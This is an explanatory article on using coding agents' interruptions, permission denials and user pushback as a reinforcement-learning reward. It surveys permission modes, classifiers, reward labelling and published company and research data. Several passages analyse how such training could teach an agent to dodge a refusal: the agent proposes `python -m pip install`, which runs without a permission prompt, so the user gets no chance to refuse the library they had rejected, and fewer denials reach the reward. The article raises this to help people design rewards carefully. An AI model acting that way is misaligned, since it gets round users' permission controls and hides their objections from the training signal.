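# Interruptions and permission denials of coding agents as a training signal

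## How users stop and refuse a coding agent, and why that could be used for training

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands in a terminal, sometimes for dozens of steps in a row, until the task looks finished. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent in the Cursor editor. The user can stop the agent halfway, refuse a step that it proposes, or complain afterwards that the result is wrong.

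Stops and refusals are attractive as training data because they leave records and come from people who know what they wanted. A company that trains its model on live use, as Cursor does, could treat every stop or refusal as negative feedback on whatever the agent had just done. This is a form of implicit feedback, which is a judgement inferred from users' actions without asking them for a rating. But users also rely on stops and refusals to control the agent, so training on them can change how the agent responds to that control as well as how well it codes.

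### One session, from task to complaint

Suppose a developer asks the agent to make the failing tests of a billing program pass. The model cannot read or change files itself. It produces text, some of which is a *tool call*, a request for one action such as reading a file or running a command. A program around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then produces its next call. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly defines the agent as the decision loop that the model drives, and the harness as the software that gives the agent context, tools and a way to execute actions.

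The agent reads `billing.py` and its tests, which needs no approval. It then runs the tests with `python -m pytest`. This also needs no approval, because the developer had grown tired of confirming test runs and set the harness to allow every command that begins with `python`. When the agent proposes an edit to `billing.py`, the harness shows the change and waits for approval. The developer accepts it and sets the harness to allow further edits without approval.

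Now the agent calls `pip install pendulum` to install a library for handling dates. No rule allows this command, so the harness shows a *permission prompt*, which displays the command and asks the developer to allow or refuse it. The developer refuses because the team takes no new libraries. This refusal is a *denial*, and the command never runs. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model in Claude Code then receives a rejection message in place of the command's output, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

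Here the agent tries a different approach and begins to write its own date library, file after file. Edits no longer need approval, so no prompt appears. The developer watches for a minute and presses Escape, which is an *interruption*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the key cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for its next instruction. The developer types that the dates are fine and that the program rounds the total too early. The agent changes one line, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. The developer opens the invoice page, still sees the old total, and tells the agent so.

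That last message is *pushback*, which comes after the agent has finished a turn (everything the agent does between a user's message and its closing reply). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts pushback into corrections, which redirect the agent or supply something it missed; rejections, which undo or refuse its work; and failure reports, like the one about the invoice page.

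The agent called `pip` without first asking the developer whether it could add a library. If it had asked this *clarifying question*, a short answer would have made the denial unnecessary, and perhaps the interruption too.

A Claude Code user can also type a correction while the agent is working, and the agent reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish. This isn't an interruption, because the agent hasn't stopped, or pushback in the sense above, because the turn hasn't ended. Anyone counting user reactions has to decide how to classify it.

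Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. These developers are early adopters of one logging tool, and a language model assigned the pushback labels, so I would not generalize the numbers to all coding.

Users deny permission even less often, relative to how often they are asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts to edit. Interruptions in the open-source sessions also cluster around plan submission. The call that submits a plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions.

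### Who answers a permission prompt

The developer in the example used several permission settings within a few minutes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, and OpenAI and Cursor document similar choices for their own agents. Most of them fit one of these types:

| Setting | What runs without a prompt | Who decides on the rest | Names in the products |
|---|---|---|---|
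| Approval of each action | Reading files | The user | Manual mode (Claude Code) |
| List of allowed commands | Reading files, and the commands on the list | The user, or a rule that refuses everything else | Allow rules (Claude Code), `untrusted` (Codex), Allowlist (Cursor) |
| Auto mode | Routine actions, and whatever a classifier passes | The classifier, with the user as fallback | Auto mode (Claude Code), `auto_review` (Codex), Auto-review (Cursor) |
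| Full auto-approval | Nearly everything | Nobody, though the user can still interrupt | `bypassPermissions` (Claude Code), `never` with full access (Codex), Run Everything (Cursor) |

The setting that the developer switched on after the first edit falls between the first two rows. With it on, Claude Code edits files in the project and runs simple file commands such as `mkdir` and `mv` without asking, but still prompts for most other commands. Some products also run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Cursor's *Run modes* describes a setup in which listed commands run immediately, other shell commands go to the sandbox where possible, and the classifier screens the rest.

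In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, can refuse the agent's actions in place of the user. The harness first applies the user's own rules. It allows most reads and most edits inside the project, and sends everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. If it blocks an action, the agent usually receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", and tries an alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user.

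A refusal in a log can therefore come from a person, a classifier or a fixed rule. Claude Code has a mode for unattended runs, `dontAsk`, in which the harness refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user for permission. Anyone training on user reactions has to filter these refusals out, because no user made them.

The permission setting also determines whether a denial can occur. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with full auto-approval, under which the absence of denials is not evidence of good judgement by the agent. Cursor has retired its Ask Every Time setting, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans. Users can still interrupt and push back under all of these settings, so interruptions and pushback are likely to make up a growing share of the training signal from users' reactions.

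### Prompts that the harness forces and questions that the model chooses

A permission prompt and a clarifying question feel similar to the user because both pause the work until someone answers. The harness shows a permission prompt when a tool call matches one of its rules, whereas the model generates a clarifying question itself. In Claude Code, it can do so by calling the `AskUserQuestion` tool.

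Training can directly change how often a model asks questions, because it changes the probability of each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It also reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops Claude Code made on its own, 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action, so an agent can evidently ask for permission even when no rule requires it to.

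Training affects permission prompts indirectly. It can't remove the rule that guards `pip install`, but it can change which command the model proposes. For example, `python -m pip install pendulum` installs the same library as the command the developer refused, but it would have run without a prompt because the developer had already allowed commands that begin with `python`. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of the terminal version have allow rules for an interpreter such as Python, and considers these practically equivalent to allowing any shell command. Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode.

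Settings also affect how often an agent asks questions, which makes it harder to measure the effect of training from a log. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and `dontAsk` blocks the question tool. If questions become rarer, the cause may be a new setting rather than a new model. Published counts also disagree on whether questions or interruptions are more common. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find the opposite in their Claude Code sessions, with questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two sets of data cover different users and months, and the counting methods may also differ.

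### From a reaction to a reward

The data needed for training already exists. Anthropic says Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, and the open-source dataset shows that researchers can recover interruptions and pushback from such logs. Training also requires a numerical signal.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a *reward*, a number that stands for how well things went. The model counts as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a coding agent, the situation is everything in front of the model at that moment (the task, the files it has read, the results of earlier calls) and the action is the next tool call or message. A *policy gradient* method lets the policy act, compares the reward with the average, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. In its simplest form the adjustment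 is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. $R$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is the average reward, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The parameters move in that direction if the reward was above average, which makes the action more probable, and in the opposite direction if it was below average.

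A small calculation shows what this does with denials. Suppose that a denial gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. At the point where the agent in the example wanted its date library, let it have three options:

- It proposes `pip install pendulum`, with probability 0.5. Users refuse this half of the time, so the average reward is −0.5.
- It corrects the rounding, with probability 0.3. Nobody refuses, and the reward is 0.
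- It runs `python -m pip install pendulum`, with probability 0.2. No prompt appears, nobody can refuse, and the reward is again 0.

The average over all three options is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Proposing the install averages 0.25 less than that, so it becomes less probable. The other two options are each 0.25 above it, so both become more probable, although one is the repair the developer wanted and the other installs the library the developer would have refused.

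A real reward would probably also count whether the tests pass, which in this session would favour the rounding fix. Test results would not help in a case where the forbidden library does solve the task.

A reward can also penalise stops and refusals without being explicitly based on them. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100. They suggest using such ratings to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the reward. When they read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. A developer who trained on these ratings would probably penalise some interruptions unintentionally.

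Training is *on-policy* when the sessions come from the current version of the model. Users react to that version, their reactions are used to update it, and the next batch of reactions is to the updated model. This keeps the data relevant to what the agent does now. However, once the agent stops proposing `pip install`, users no longer have a chance to allow or deny it. If the agent has switched to the `python` version instead, the new batch contains fewer denials.

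If training counts a stop or a refusal as a bad outcome, the agent can lower its denial rate and improve its score either by proposing better actions or by giving the user fewer chances to refuse.

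## How user reactions are turned into reward, and what companies say they do

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes in some detail how Cursor trains a coding agent on its own users. The company serves its Composer model to users, computes a reward from their responses, updates the model and releases the result, as often as every five hours. The paper does not mention denials or interruptions. Research groups disclose more than Cursor about how they label reactions and update the model, but most of them worked with simulated users, or with people chatting to a model rather than supervising an agent.

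Jackson and colleagues train on live use because the user is the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. A test environment can reproduce the computer that runs Composer's commands quite well, but a model that plays the user introduces errors. Training on live use avoids those errors, though the data is noisier and customers receive models that are still changing.

To train a model on a user's reaction, a developer has to record the reaction, label it, decide which part of the agent's output it concerns, and then update, test and deploy the model. Choices at each step can determine whether the refused `pip install` from the earlier example leads to a penalty.

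### Recording the event

Cursor's pipeline starts in the client, the program on the user's machine, where code turns the user's interactions into a signal. Developers have to decide which events this code records and how much context it includes.

To interpret a denial, the trainer needs to know the proposed command, the permission setting, and who or what refused it. The trainer also needs a record of approvals to see how common denials are. Twenty denials out of 40 prompts suggest that something is wrong with the agent, whereas twenty out of 700 may only reflect an occasional bad proposal. Recording all this creates a privacy risk, since commands and the code around them can contain passwords or customer data.

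*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open system that trains a personal agent while someone uses it. The server trains only on the agent's main replies and tool results. It excludes side requests, such as those that organise the agent's memory, because they aren't part of its work on the task. Each request also carries a session identifier, so that one user's complaint isn't attached to another user's session.

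Reactions also arrive at different speeds. A user answers a permission prompt before the command runs, but may find a bug days after the session. Most Composer interactions are short, and Jackson and colleagues say feedback comes within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect this to change as agents work for hours in the background. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result. A five-hour cycle can't include feedback that arrives after it ends, so training favours quick reactions.

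### Turning the event into a label

In code completion the label is almost automatic. Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trained Tab on these reactions before it tried a similar approach with Composer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

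$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so a suggestion is worth showing only if that chance is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually used also took account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data on it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

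Even this kind of training needs a rule for how to count no response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reconstruction of it, built on RLinf's reinforcement learning software and the coding plugin Continue. The plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user does something else or does nothing for 10 seconds. If a developer studies a long suggestion for 12 seconds before deciding to take it, the plugin has already reported a rejection.

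In the published RLinf experiment, another language model took the place of users and scored each completion from 0 to 10, because the team lacked enough live traffic. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on the test set, overtaking a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, which scored 6.5. The same scoring model supplied both the training reward and the test result, so the improvement is evidence that the small model learned to write completions which that model rates highly. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the ten-second rule produces useful labels.

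An acceptance can also mislead, since developers sometimes accept a suggestion and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new completion model in Copilot, its coding assistant, had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Counting retained characters excludes text that the user soon deletes, but the company training the model has to wait longer for the label.

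Users often react to agents in sentences, which a language model can label at scale. The model's instructions have to define what counts as a complaint, and published instructions differ on this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats a changed request as neutral when the agent had done what the user originally asked. The OpenClaw-RL prompt instead includes the rule "A change request IS negative feedback". The table applies both sets of rules to three examples from *The Verification Horizon*.

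| What the user does | Label in *The Verification Horizon* | Label under the rules of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for auto-login in place of the "remember me" option that the agent built as requested | Neutral | −1 |
| Says "Okay" and moves to the next test scenario, without comment on the last one | Neutral | Probably +1, because the user moves on |
| Pastes an error message from running the agent's code | Negative | −1 |

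Under the OpenClaw-RL rules, an agent loses reward when its user has a new idea. This might be tolerable if users had new ideas equally often after every kind of action, but they probably have more when they can see a working result. In that case, the rules would penalise agents for delivering working results.

Labels can also merge events that a trainer would want to keep apart. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) includes a prompt for finding pushback in a user study of coding agents. The prompt's categories are "corrected", "rejected", "interrupted" and "redirected", and "rejected" covers both reverting finished work and refusing a tool call. A reward based on this label would penalise both equally, even though the agent has changed the project only in the first case. When a tool call is refused, the agent has asked and then done nothing, which is how the permission system should work.

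A denial can become a penalty without anyone writing a rule about denials. The OpenClaw-RL judge scores tool results as well as user messages, with +1 for a successful result and −1 for an error or failure that the agent caused. In Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message after a denial, so if a developer ran the judge's prompt on Claude Code logs, the refused `pip install pendulum` would probably score −1. The `python -m pip` version, which runs without a permission prompt, would return a normal result and probably score +1. This is an inference from the wording of the judge's prompt, and Yinjie Wang and colleagues report no experiment with denials.

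### Deciding which action the label belongs to

When a user denies permission, they refuse a particular tool call. When they interrupt the agent, it is harder to tell which action they objected to. In the earlier example, the developer watched the agent write a date library for about a minute before pressing Escape. The tool call running at that moment may have been for the library's fourth file, but the agent's mistake was deciding to write a library at all.

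Baumann and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A user asked the agent to update a README file, but the agent started running installation commands in the shell. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The penalty clearly belongs on the first installation command, even if the user only reacted at the third or fourth.

The simplest alternative is to penalise the whole turn. A turn $a$ consists of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ (a token is a word or part of a word), and its log-probability is the sum of theirs:

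$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. A reward of −1 on the turn pushes down every term in the sum. The agent becomes less likely to write the date library, but also less likely to read `billing.py` and run the tests first, which was sensible. Over many sessions the sensible steps also turn up in turns that users like, so the errors should partly cancel out. This is one reason why such training needs so much data.

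Researchers can also ignore the user's immediate reaction and look at what became of the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from a group behind the open-source coding agent OpenHands, did this with real users' sessions in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's signal that it had finished. They then traced the commits in pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) back to the segments that produced them. The label, called code survival, is the share of lines in those commits that remain in the final merged version. If a segment's commits contain 40 added or changed lines and 30 remain, its survival is 0.75.

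Only 4% of segments received a survival label, and 6% could be linked to whether the pull request was merged. To make use of the rest, the group had a language model check every segment for 24 features. Thirteen are problems in the agent's behaviour, such as taking risky actions without permission. Others describe the user's next message, such as a request to undo the work. Two record infrastructure failures, one for external failures and one for those caused by the agent's earlier actions. The group then trained a *critic*, a smaller model that reads a segment and predicts both these features and the outcome.

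The critic's predictions for real users were only modestly accurate. Xingyao Wang and colleagues measured how often a critic scores a successful segment above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best critic for code survival reached 0.69. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45, so passing automated tests did not predict whether users would keep the code.

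The researchers propose the critic as a reward model for reinforcement learning, but tested it in other ways. They had it choose among eight attempts at benchmark tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Its choices succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choices. They also fine-tuned a coding model on segments with high critic scores. The model then solved 239 of 500 tasks, up from 233, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training on segments whose code had actually survived in full raised the number to 252.

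This method would miss many interruptions and permission denials. A segment ends when the agent signals that it has finished, and the features for user reactions require a message after that point. An interrupted turn has no such signal, and a denied command leaves no lines of code whose survival could be measured.

### Updating the model from a score and a hint

A score of −1 indicates that something was wrong, but not what would have been better. The user's message often contains that information too, and OpenClaw-RL uses it along with the score.

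To produce the score, a judge model reads the agent's output and the next user message or tool result, then returns +1, −1 or 0. The developer can query the judge several times and take the majority result. Policy gradient methods for language models often compare several attempts at the same request, but a live user sees only one. Yinjie Wang and colleagues therefore use the judge's score without subtracting an average, setting $b = 0$ in the update formula given earlier. A −1 then makes an output less probable even if every alternative would also have received −1.

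For the hint, the judge decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into one to three sentences. Their example of such a reaction is a user who says "you should have checked the file first". The system adds the hint to the original prompt and runs the same model again on the output it had already produced. This does not generate a new answer. It shows how probable each token would have been if the model had known the hint in advance. For a candidate token $v$, the training signal is

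$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_{\text{hint}}(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\; -C,\; +C\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{hint}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities with and without the hint. The weight $w_v$ is larger for tokens the model was already likely to produce. The clip keeps the difference between $-C$ and $C$ so that one extreme value can't dominate the update. Training raises the probability of tokens that the hint makes more likely and lowers that of the others.

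A poor hint can pull the model far from its normal behaviour and make training unstable. The system therefore writes up to three hints and keeps the one under which the model's four most likely tokens overlap most with its most likely tokens without a hint. In a test with a larger model, learning the users' preferences took 12.5 sessions with this selection and 16.1 with a hint picked at random.

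A single language model simulated those users. It played a student who wanted homework help without obvious signs of AI, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Training succeeded once the model's first reply satisfied the user's preference in three consecutive sessions. When all three users trained one model together, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with scores and hints combined, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. When each user had a separate model, the combination took 15.0 sessions, about the same as two systems that store preferences in a memory and leave the model unchanged.

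The experiments show that a small model can pick up a consistent preference quickly, but not how well the method works when developers stop an agent for many different reasons. The group also trained agents on software tasks, but the feedback came from tests and other program output. They warn that misleading or malicious user feedback could poison a model trained this way, and call for stronger filtering of the data.

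### Updating the model from the user's own words

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on user complaints without a judge. A model can often correct its answer after reading the user's complaint, so the method trains it towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen the complaint. This is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model with extra information serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

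Each training example consists of the conversation so far, the model's response and the user's next message. The method places that message in the prompt, marked as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculates a value for each token of the original response:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token under the original prompt, and $q_i$ is its probability once the prompt includes the user's next message. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value less likely.

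In one of their examples, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 originally and 0.05 once the complaint is in the prompt, its value is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. If "YES" itself went from 0.8 to 0.9, its value is about +0.12, so training slightly reinforces the correct answer even though the user complained about the extra words.

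The main experiment used real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers started with a subset selected for signs of feedback and kept the roughly 14,000 conversations in which the user had replied at least once, which gave about 50,000 examples. After training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved on all five benchmark scores in the main comparison. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models answer general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model gained more on that test, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

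The quality of the conversations also mattered. When the group trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a random sample of WildChat, the model still improved at general requests, but its score on the hard prompts dropped from 14.0 to 13.4. The responses in these logs came from older OpenAI models, so the data was not on-policy. The group tested on-policy learning separately with simulated users. After 50 interactions, a model trained this way beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons.

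The method is attractive for agents because its signal depends on what the user wrote. In the earlier example, the developer explained after the interruption that the dates were fine and that the program rounded the total too early. With this message in the prompt, the model should assign a much lower probability to the date library and about the same probability as before to the test run. This would solve much of the problem of identifying which action was at fault, but Kleine Buening and colleagues worked with chat and did not test the method on interrupted agents.

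The method would not help when a user presses Escape and closes the terminal, because there is no next message to put in the prompt. A refusal without an explanation is nearly as unhelpful, because it doesn't show whether the user objected to the library, the version or the timing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

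Cursor uses a related technique to train a later model, Composer 2.5. According to the DevOps.com article *Cursor’s Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point in a long task where the model could have behaved better, and uses the model's probabilities with the hint as the training target. One example is a call to a tool that does not exist. The harness can detect this error without user feedback, so the technique is not evidence that Cursor trains on users' corrections.

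### Testing the new version and giving it to users

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version of Composer. After updating the model, Cursor runs the new version through evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if there is no significant regression. These tests can reveal that a model has become worse at coding, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether any test includes a user who can refuse a command or stop the agent.

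The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They argue that older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even on-policy data is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress. OpenClaw-RL, by contrast, updated its model after every 16 samples, but its simulated users repeated the same few preferences in every session.

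Cursor then compared versions by giving them to different groups of users, a procedure known as A/B testing. For Composer 1.5 it reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three improved with real users. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. The figures also don't show why users complained less. Part of the reason may be that people are more patient with a faster agent.

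Interruptions would be harder to test this way because they are rarer. Pushback was about ten times as common in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. At the rates they found, an A/B test needs about 365,000 turns per group to detect a 3% relative fall in interruptions, but only about 21,000 to detect the same relative fall in pushback, under the standard assumptions of a 5% significance level, 80% power and independent turns. A company of Cursor's size can collect either number of turns, but a small team probably can't collect enough to tell whether a new version causes more interruptions.

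With frequent deployment, users also get each version before anyone knows how they will react to it. RLinf recommends starting with users who have opted in to experimental models. This limits the damage from a bad update, but these users may tolerate more from an agent than others would.

### What users agree to

A company needs permission to train on users' interaction data. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's rules for Copilot have allowed the company to train on such data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out in the settings. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, as are enterprise-owned repositories. Users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement stay opted out.

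The data includes prompts, code shown to the model, file names, navigation patterns, ratings, and outputs that the user accepted or modified. It also includes "interactions with Copilot features", which could cover a refused command or a stopped agent, though GitHub lists neither. GitHub had previously trained on data from Microsoft employees, and says this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

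According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train AI models on their inputs and outputs unless they opt out. Opting out stops collection from that point on. GitHub says that it does not train on code stored in private repositories, but that code can enter the training data if Copilot processes it during a session. It also promises not to give the data to outside model providers for their own training.

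These exemptions affect what a model could learn. Companies with strict rules about new libraries or production systems are likely to buy business plans, so their employees' refusals would be missing from the data. An auditor also has to check Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Cursor's terms for each plan, because a vendor can treat the same action differently depending on who pays for the account.

### What companies have confirmed about denials and interruptions

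None of these company accounts confirms that a denial or an interruption earns a negative reward. There is firm evidence that Cursor trained Tab on rejected suggestions and trains Composer on user responses. Jackson and colleagues also say that part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, and that invalid tool calls count as negative examples. They added the rule about invalid tool calls after the model learned to exploit its absence. They list dissatisfied follow-ups as a result of the A/B test but do not say whether the reward includes them.

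GitHub's terms permit training on a wide range of interactions, but they don't describe a reward. Anthropic publishes how often Claude Code users refuse permission prompts, so it does count refusals. It has also said that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions. Neither shows whether a refusal affects training.

A company could also truthfully say that it does not use interruptions as a reward and still penalise many of them. In the example, the developer stopped the agent and explained what was wrong in the next message. A classifier for dissatisfied follow-ups would very likely flag that message, even if the log did not record the Escape key. To rule this out, an auditor would need to see whether the reward has a separate term for stops and refusals, and also how it treats the messages that follow them.

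## What an interruption or a denial says about the agent's action

When a user interrupts a coding agent or denies it permission, the agent has often done something wrong. But users also stop an agent because they already have what they need, so a reward of −1 for every interruption or denial would sometimes penalize an agent that did nothing wrong. They also approve many commands that they should have refused. Before scoring interruptions and denials, a trainer has to estimate how often each of these cases occurs. The published data allows rough estimates, mostly for Claude Code.

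### Why users interrupt

Anthropic examined a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Claude read each one along with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons for interrupting. Anthropic gives the shares below but doesn't say which reasons imply a fault, so the last column is only an interpretation.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | Was the agent at fault? |
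|---|---|---|
| The user supplies missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Often, unless the agent could not have known |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Yes if it did too much, no if a server or a test run was slow |
| The user has had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wants to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | No |
| The user changes the requirements | 5% | No |

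If Claude's labels are right, at least 19% of interruptions are not evidence of a fault. A user who stops the agent because they have had enough help may be pleased with it. The two reasons that can imply a fault account for 49% of interruptions. Anthropic says its list of reasons is not exhaustive, and the remaining 32% may or may not indicate a fault.

Interruptions and denials are hardest to judge when the reason is missing context. In the billing example, the developer pressed Escape and explained that the program rounded the total too early. If the failing test printed the expected and actual totals, the agent could have worked this out, and the interruption is evidence of a real mistake. If only the developer knew the rounding rule, the agent could at best have asked about it, yet a fixed penalty treats both cases the same.

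Slowness is ambiguous too. An agent may be slow because it is doing too much, such as rewriting six files for a one-line fix. But it can look just as stuck to someone watching the terminal when it is waiting eight minutes for the full test suite, even if running the tests was the right decision.

Developers describe their interventions mostly as disagreements about the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, who said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. Interruptions deserve attention because automated tests often miss such faults. Code can pass every test and still not be what anyone wanted. However, respondents probably remember disagreeing with the agent better than stopping it because they were done.

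### Experienced users interrupt more

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in around 9%. Experienced users also turn on full auto-approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions use it in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who have reached 750 use it in over 40%.

Anthropic explains both trends by a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time made beginners more likely to approve each action. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so the experienced users had used the product heavily for a few months.

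A rising interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse. Suppose that half of a company's turns come from new users and half from experienced ones, with the rates above. The overall rate is 7%. If experienced users later account for three quarters of the turns, the rate rises to 8% even though the model hasn't changed. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions get a similar mix of users. But if a reward is computed directly from reactions, the same action gets a lower reward on average when an experienced user is watching.

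The same objection can also lead to either a denial or an interruption, depending on the user. A new user who doesn't want a library denies the `pip install` at the prompt, while an experienced user with auto-approval sees the command run and presses Escape. A reward that counts only one of these events misses the other user's objection. The user may matter more here than the kind of work, since Wu and colleagues found that reported autonomy varied much more between developers than between development activities.

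### Why two sets of logs give different rates

Baumann and colleagues measured interruptions and questions in SWE-chat, their dataset of open-source sessions, and compared their Claude Code sessions with Anthropic's results.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Interactive users of Claude Code | 589 users, in public projects with opt-in logging |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
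| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Interruptions | 5% of turns (new users) to about 9% (experienced users) | 4.5% of turns |
| Clarifying questions | More frequent than interruptions | About 3% of Claude Code turns |

The open-source developers interrupt slightly less often than Anthropic's beginners, although as early adopters they might be expected to interrupt about as often as its experienced users. One likely reason is that some failed sessions are missing from the dataset. Baumann and colleagues point out that if a user abandons the agent's output entirely, nobody commits the log and the session is never included. This would remove many interruptions that ended with the user giving up. The open-source developers' turns are also shorter, which leaves less time to interrupt. About 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company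 behind the logging tool, so one team's habits strongly influence the averages.

The disagreement about questions may come mostly from how they were counted. The open-source logs contain 8,601 calls to Claude Code's question tool for about 229,000 user prompts, or just under 4 per 100. This is close to the reported rate of questions, so Baumann and colleagues probably counted mainly questions asked through that tool. Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and say why it had stopped. If a turn ended with a question in ordinary text, such as "Should I also update the tests?", Anthropic's method could count it as a stop for clarification, while the open-source data could leave it out.

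Pushback followed 45.7% of turns, but this isn't the rate at which the agent failed, because the labelling instructions count a user who changes the requirements mid-task as making a correction. The model that applied these instructions also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test messages.

Some pushback is about taste. The SWE-chat dataset's website, *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), includes a session in which the user asked for a short random identifier in a name, then told the agent not to write a separate function for it, then chose a different default name. An agent could hardly have guessed all of these preferences. Pushback also depends on the type of work. Baumann and colleagues found it after 74% of prompts about a program's visual interface, where users can immediately see what they want changed.

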